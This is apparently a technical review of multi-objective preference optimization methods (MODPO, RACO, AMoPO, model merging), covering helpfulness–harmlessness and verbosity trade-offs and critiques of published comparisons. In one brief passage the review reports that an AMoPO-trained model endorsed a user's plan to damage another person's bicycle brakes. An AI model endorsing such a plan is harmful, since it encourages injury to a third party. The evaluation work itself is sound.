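To train towards shorter answers, Tsoi and Dönmez reversed the sign of the verbosity reward model's margin. At $w = 0.1$, the resulting model averaged 41 words per answer, compared with 202 for the reference model and 528 for the model trained towards longer answers at the same weight. Its helpfulness was 0.573, below the reference model's 0.621. As the weight on helpfulness rose to 0.9, answers grew to 275 words and helpfulness to 0.690.

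Reversing the sign turns every agreement into a conflict, so the two conflict rates for verbosity add up to one. The correlation also changes sign, which wrongly suggests that helpfulness fits better with shorter answers. In the dataset, more verbose responses tend to be rated more helpful, but among the reference model's own answers, the longer ones tend to be rated less helpful, perhaps because they ramble. The conflict rate describes the pairs that MODPO trains on, which may be why it was the better guide here.

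### Margin models that saw only conflicting pairs

If conflict causes trade-offs, training the margin reward model only on conflicting pairs should make the trade-off stronger. Tsoi and Dönmez tried this while keeping the helpfulness labels fixed. For instruction following, with the 512-token limit and $w = 0.1$, the language model trained with this margin model scored 0.412 on helpfulness and 0.511 on instruction following. When the margin model was trained on both conflicting and non-conflicting pairs, the scores were 0.445 and 0.482.

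This looks like the start of a trade-off, but the answers also shrank from 714 words to 212. Shorter answers had already raised UltraFeedback scores in the re-decoding test, so length may explain the better instruction following.

The restricted margin model may also be a poor estimate of the added objective, instruction following. In every pair it learned from, the response that followed instructions better was the less helpful one, so the model could fit the labels by penalizing helpfulness. MODPO's derivation requires a score for instruction following itself.

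The same experiment on verbosity gave a different result because the researchers had defined conflict before reversing the sign. The "conflicting" pairs were those in which the more helpful response was less verbose, so after the reversal the margin and the helpfulness labels agreed on them. With the 2,048-token limit, helpfulness rose as expected, from 0.621 to about 0.70 at every weight, but answers became more verbose at the higher weights. With the 512-token limit, helpfulness fell at every weight and verbosity rose sharply. The margin model for that limit was trained on only about 900 pairs, compared with about 3,500 at the higher limit. Because the subsets differ in size and content as well as conflict, Tsoi and Dönmez treat the results as descriptive.

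### Removing the conflicting pairs

The 2025 paper *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* found that the Pareto fronts of MODPO and DPO soups got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose. It proposed reducing the conflict by rewriting responses so that the objectives agree.

Other evidence suggests that developers shouldn't simply discard conflicting pairs. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed a way of choosing which pairs to label and for which objective. They tested it with three models on PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Excluding conflicting pairs, while using the same number of labels on other pairs, lowered the average reward for all nine combinations of model and dataset. When conflicting pairs were allowed, they made up 50% to 60% of the selected pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF and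 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. HelpSteer has five objectives, and a pair counts as conflicting if any two of them disagree.

Vu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't satisfy both objectives on a conflicting pair, so at least one of the two labels should still change the model. On a pair without conflict, both labels may just match what the model already prefers. They trained with separate DPO losses and used reward models instead of human labellers, so the result may not hold exactly for MODPO.

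Conflicting pairs are also worth keeping because MODPO's target for each pair is the weighted sum of the two reward gaps. If the same response scores higher on both rewards, the target favours it at every weight, and the weight changes only the strength of the preference. A dataset without conflicts therefore contains no direct evidence about how the model should choose when one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless.

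### Eleven weights on safety data

In their second study, Tsoi and Dönmez closely followed the original MODPO safety experiment, training Alpaca-7B on 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. At $w = 0$ they used the DPO model that supplied the harmlessness margin. The table shows how public reward and cost models scored the answers to prompts from 700 held-out pairs. A higher reward means a more helpful answer, and a higher cost means a more harmful one.

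| Weight on helpfulness | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 |
| 1.0 | 8.48 | 13.20 |

The overall trend matches the theory's prediction, but three models are worse on both scores than a neighbour. The models trained at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 are less helpful and more harmful than those trained at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. A developer who wanted the balance at 0.7 would have done better to use the model trained at 0.6.

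The KL penalty could in principle explain this, because a model trained at a neighbouring weight might score higher on both rewards by moving further from the reference model. But if every model were exactly optimal, the helpfulness reward minus the harmlessness reward would never fall as $w$ rises, whatever the KL divergences. If cost is treated as negative harmlessness, this difference is reward plus cost. It falls from 14.3 to 14.1 between $w = 0.6$ and $w = 0.7$, and from 17.6 to 16.7 between $w = 0.8$ and $w = 0.9$. If the public scorers matched the training rewards, at least one model in each pair was not optimal.

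Two of the ten pairs of neighbouring models are in the wrong order on helpfulness, and chance in training is a likely reason. The rewards scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 0.9, about the same as the average rise from one weight to the next. If all of this scatter were random, about a quarter of neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order. Some of the scatter could also come from a real bend in the front.

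Each weight had one training run with one seed, so the data can't distinguish between these possibilities. Tsoi and Dönmez calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals can show that two trained models differ, but not that the difference would recur after retraining. The study supports the broad trend from harmless to helpful, but it gives no reason to think that 0.7 is an inherently bad weight. Repeated runs at a few weights would show how far apart two weights must be before a developer can rely on the order of their results.

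### Choosing or merging trained models

Each weighting needs its own training run, so Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether existing models could replace new ones. They tried to match the models trained at weightings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 using the other six models and, separately, a smaller set of three trained at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Nearest-model selection uses the trained model whose weight is closest to the target. With six models, each target lies halfway between two trained weights, and the researchers always chose the lower weight. Merging averages the LoRA adapters of the two neighbouring models. Each adapter changes the network by the product of two matrices. Merging averages the matrices separately, which is not the same as averaging the products, so the merged network may not be exactly halfway between its neighbours.

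| Method | Average reward difference | Average cost difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

These averages leave out the target at 0.5, which was one of the three models in the smaller set. Merging came closest overall, but part of its lead in the table comes from giving ties to the lower weight when two models were equally near the target. For example, the model at 0.2 matched the target at 0.1 much more closely than the model at 0 did. Giving ties to the higher weight would have lowered the combined average for nearest-model selection from 1.69 to 1.44, compared with 1.14 for merging.

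A directly trained model may itself have turned out badly, so closeness to it is also a questionable goal. At a weight of 0.9, the selected neighbour is 1.05 away from the directly trained model in reward, even though it is more helpful and less harmful. The merged model for 0.3 was also better than the directly trained one on both scores. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly when the exact behaviour at a weight matters. It would be safer to evaluate the trained, neighbouring and merged models, preferably on held-out prompts, and choose by their scores.

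Another option is a single model that takes the objective weights in its prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained one with reinforcement learning, training it more on the weightings where it performed worst. This took 9 GPU hours on BeaverTails, compared with 102 for eleven separate MORLHF runs. They did not include MODPO in the comparison.

### The objection from conflicting gradients

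A more basic criticism, made by Chen, Li and colleagues in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (ICML 2026), is that no choice of weight resolves a conflict. They argue that when the gradients of two objectives conflict, a step along their weighted sum may improve one objective and harm the other, even when a different step would improve both. They include MODPO's weighted margins in this criticism.

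Their method, RACO, uses preference labels for every objective and no reward models. At each training step it computes the gradient $g_i$ of an ordinary DPO loss for each objective, and the weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It then adds a correction:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G}{\lVert\tilde G\rVert}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The parameters move in the direction of $-d$, and $c$ sets the size of the correction. The coefficients $p_i$ come from an earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent, which finds the step near the weighted gradient that most helps the objective gaining least. That method can give a large share of the correction to an objective the user considers unimportant, so Chen and colleagues cap each $p_i$ at the user's weight, $w_i$.

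No correction can help both objectives on a single conflicting pair. One DPO loss makes answer A more likely relative to B, and the other does the reverse, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Any improvement on both objectives has to come from other pairs in the batch.

The convergence theorem also weakens the objection. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Plain loss weighting, the method they criticize, is also meant to reach a point where that gradient is zero. RACO may take a different path or reach a different solution when several exist, but the weighted loss still defines what counts as a solution. The proof also assumes gradients from the full dataset, while the experiments used small batches.

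Their own worked example shows that the end point of training changes little. It has two prompts and two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, that disagree on both prompts. The table gives the losses at the start and after 100 steps.

| Method | Loss, weight 0.05 | Loss, weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted gradient | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without the limit | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
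| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The plain weighted gradient has almost reached the lowest possible weighted loss here, about 0.20, but RACO has not. RACO was ahead after the first step, with a weighted loss of 0.39 against 0.42, but its correction pointed almost exactly along the weighted gradient, so it mainly lengthened the step. None of the methods improved both objectives over 100 steps.

RACO also shares loss weighting's insensitivity to the size of a harm, which MODPO's margin does take into account.

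### What the RACO experiments compared

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with plain DPO loss weighting and with *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). Like loss weighting, AMoPO adds up one preference loss per objective, but it drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, and adds a description of the relevant objective to each prompt. The original method samples the weights using the model's average token probabilities rather than letting users set them, so the comparison with RACO presumably used fixed weights.

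On Reddit summaries, the objectives were overall quality and brevity, and they preferred different summaries in 60% of the 92,858 training examples. For each objective, the researchers measured the average of

$$\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)$$

over 2,000 held-out pairs. RACO raised this measure for both objectives with Qwen3-4B, while the other methods generally raised only the one with more weight. It also had the best front with both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

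This is weaker evidence about conflict than it seems. On a conflicting pair, the winner for quality is the loser for brevity, so the two values always add up to one. Any increase in their sum must come from pairs on which the objectives agree. Larger steps or longer training could also raise the measure by making the model more confident about those pairs. The measure also uses total log-probabilities, which AMoPO doesn't train.

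The tests on generated answers avoid this problem. RACO had better Pareto fronts for the quality and faithfulness of summaries, as scored by separate judge models, and generally for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. In one BeaverTails prompt, the user planned to damage another person's bicycle brakes. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the AMoPO model called this a great plan, while the RACO model advised against it and suggested talking to the person.

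GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared answers on BeaverTails. At a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the baseline. At lower weights it lost to the baseline in several cases, once with a win rate of 43%. The percentages are consistent with 83 prompts judged twice, which would give a standard error of about five points, so the narrow wins are uncertain. Chen and colleagues also tuned $c$ for different models, using values from 0.4 to 0.8.

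The RACO experiments did not test MODPO's margin loss. The RACO paper calls DPO loss weighting a MODPO baseline, but Zhou and colleagues introduced loss weighting as a competitor to MODPO and found that it did worse than MODPO on synthetic labels. RACO's advantage over loss weighting therefore doesn't establish an advantage over MODPO.

Two of their statements about MODPO are also wrong or misleading. In a comparison table, they say that users can't specify weights, although $w$ is an explicit part of the loss. They also say that each weighting requires new reward models, but Zhou and colleagues state that developers can train the margin reward models once for all weights or use public ones. The formula confirms that the reward models don't depend on the weights, because $w$ only multiplies the reward difference.

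### What weighted sums can reach

If a model can represent any distribution over responses, weighted sums with a KL penalty reach the whole Pareto front. This is a stronger reply to the claim that weighted sums are inadequate.

To see why, we can score each objective by its expected reward minus the KL penalty. If we average the output probabilities of any two models, $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, the mixture's expected reward on each objective is exactly the average of theirs. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most the average of theirs, because KL divergence is convex. The mixture therefore scores at least as well on every objective as the midpoint between the two models, so the front can't curve inward. Each point on such a front has a straight line that touches it from outside, and the slope of that line gives the weights at which the point is optimal.

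For a trained network, the argument fails at the mixing step. Averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their output probabilities, and there may be no parameters that produce the averaged probabilities. The front for that network can then have a dent, where the models are not optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives. Chen and colleagues are right that weighted sums can miss these regions, although their own method also converges to critical points of a weighted sum.

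A developer could fill such a dent by picking one of the two models at random for each prompt. This achieves the average of the two models' rewards, but half the users might get an unhelpful answer and the other half a harmful one, even though the developer wanted every answer to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

The same distinction helps to explain a constructed example in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), where existing methods, including DPO on a weighted reward, missed a known Pareto front. A baseline that maximized one reward while keeping the other above a threshold came close to it. That baseline picks a single best response, and fronts made of single responses can have concave sections. Suppose three answers have helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is the only compromise, and neither of the others beats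 it on both rewards. But at every weight, one of the other two has a weighted reward of at least 0.5, so the third never has the highest. With a KL penalty, a uniform reference model, equal weights and beta at 0.1, the optimal model would still choose the third answer 16% of the time. Maximizing helpfulness with a harmlessness threshold of 0.4 would select it directly.

Weighted sums do have a weaker guarantee that also covers limited networks. Lee and colleagues note that if a model maximizes a sum with positive weights, no other model in the same class can improve on one objective without losing on another. This holds only if training finds the maximum. The three models that did worse than their neighbours on PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that, in practice, imperfect training may matter more than non-convex regions of the Pareto front.

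### MODPO as a baseline in other papers

Several papers from 2025 compare new methods with MODPO, but few test its trade-offs closely. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2 and compared methods on three general tests of instruction following. For MODPO, they describe using helpfulness labels with a margin from a correctness reward model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on two tests. On the third, MT-Bench, the methods in the table differed by less than 0.3 points out of 10. SimPO is a single-objective method that, like AMoPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model.

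| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 66.8% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| SPO | 41.2% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 71.2% |
| MODPO | 52.8% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 68.8% |
| AMoPO | 58.5% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 73.4% |

MODPO's win rates were clearly higher than DPO's with the smaller model, but the two were about level with the larger one. AMoPO did best throughout. Its adaptive weights explain little of this lead, since it still scored 57.6% and 63.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with equal fixed weights. SimPO's results suggest that averaging over tokens accounts for much of the advantage with the 7B model. Each answer received only one overall verdict, so these tests can't show whether a method follows the user's weights.

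*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* tested conflict more directly, using a subset of data in which helpfulness and honesty preferences disagree. MODPO scored 0.613 on helpfulness and 0.339 on honesty. Ordinary DPO trained on both objectives deteriorated severely, especially on honesty. The paper's own method, which gives each objective a separate output layer, performed about as well as MODPO or better. MODPO therefore seems to work better than training one output layer on contradictory labels when objectives often conflict.

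Results in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* are less favourable to MODPO, whose normalized rewards on a three-objective task were 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. The paper reports that its own constrained method achieved the most balanced result. However, the paper equates MODPO with DPO on a weighted reward. If the researchers relabelled the pairs by that reward, they tested a method that discards the size of the reward gaps, which MODPO's margin is meant to preserve.

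*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports that on BeaverTails, MODPO did much worse than the paper's own method, which came close to MORLHF. This conflicts with the original experiments, in which MODPO roughly matched MORLHF on the same kind of data. Differences in the margin reward model or the stopping point, or luck with a single run, could each produce such a gap.
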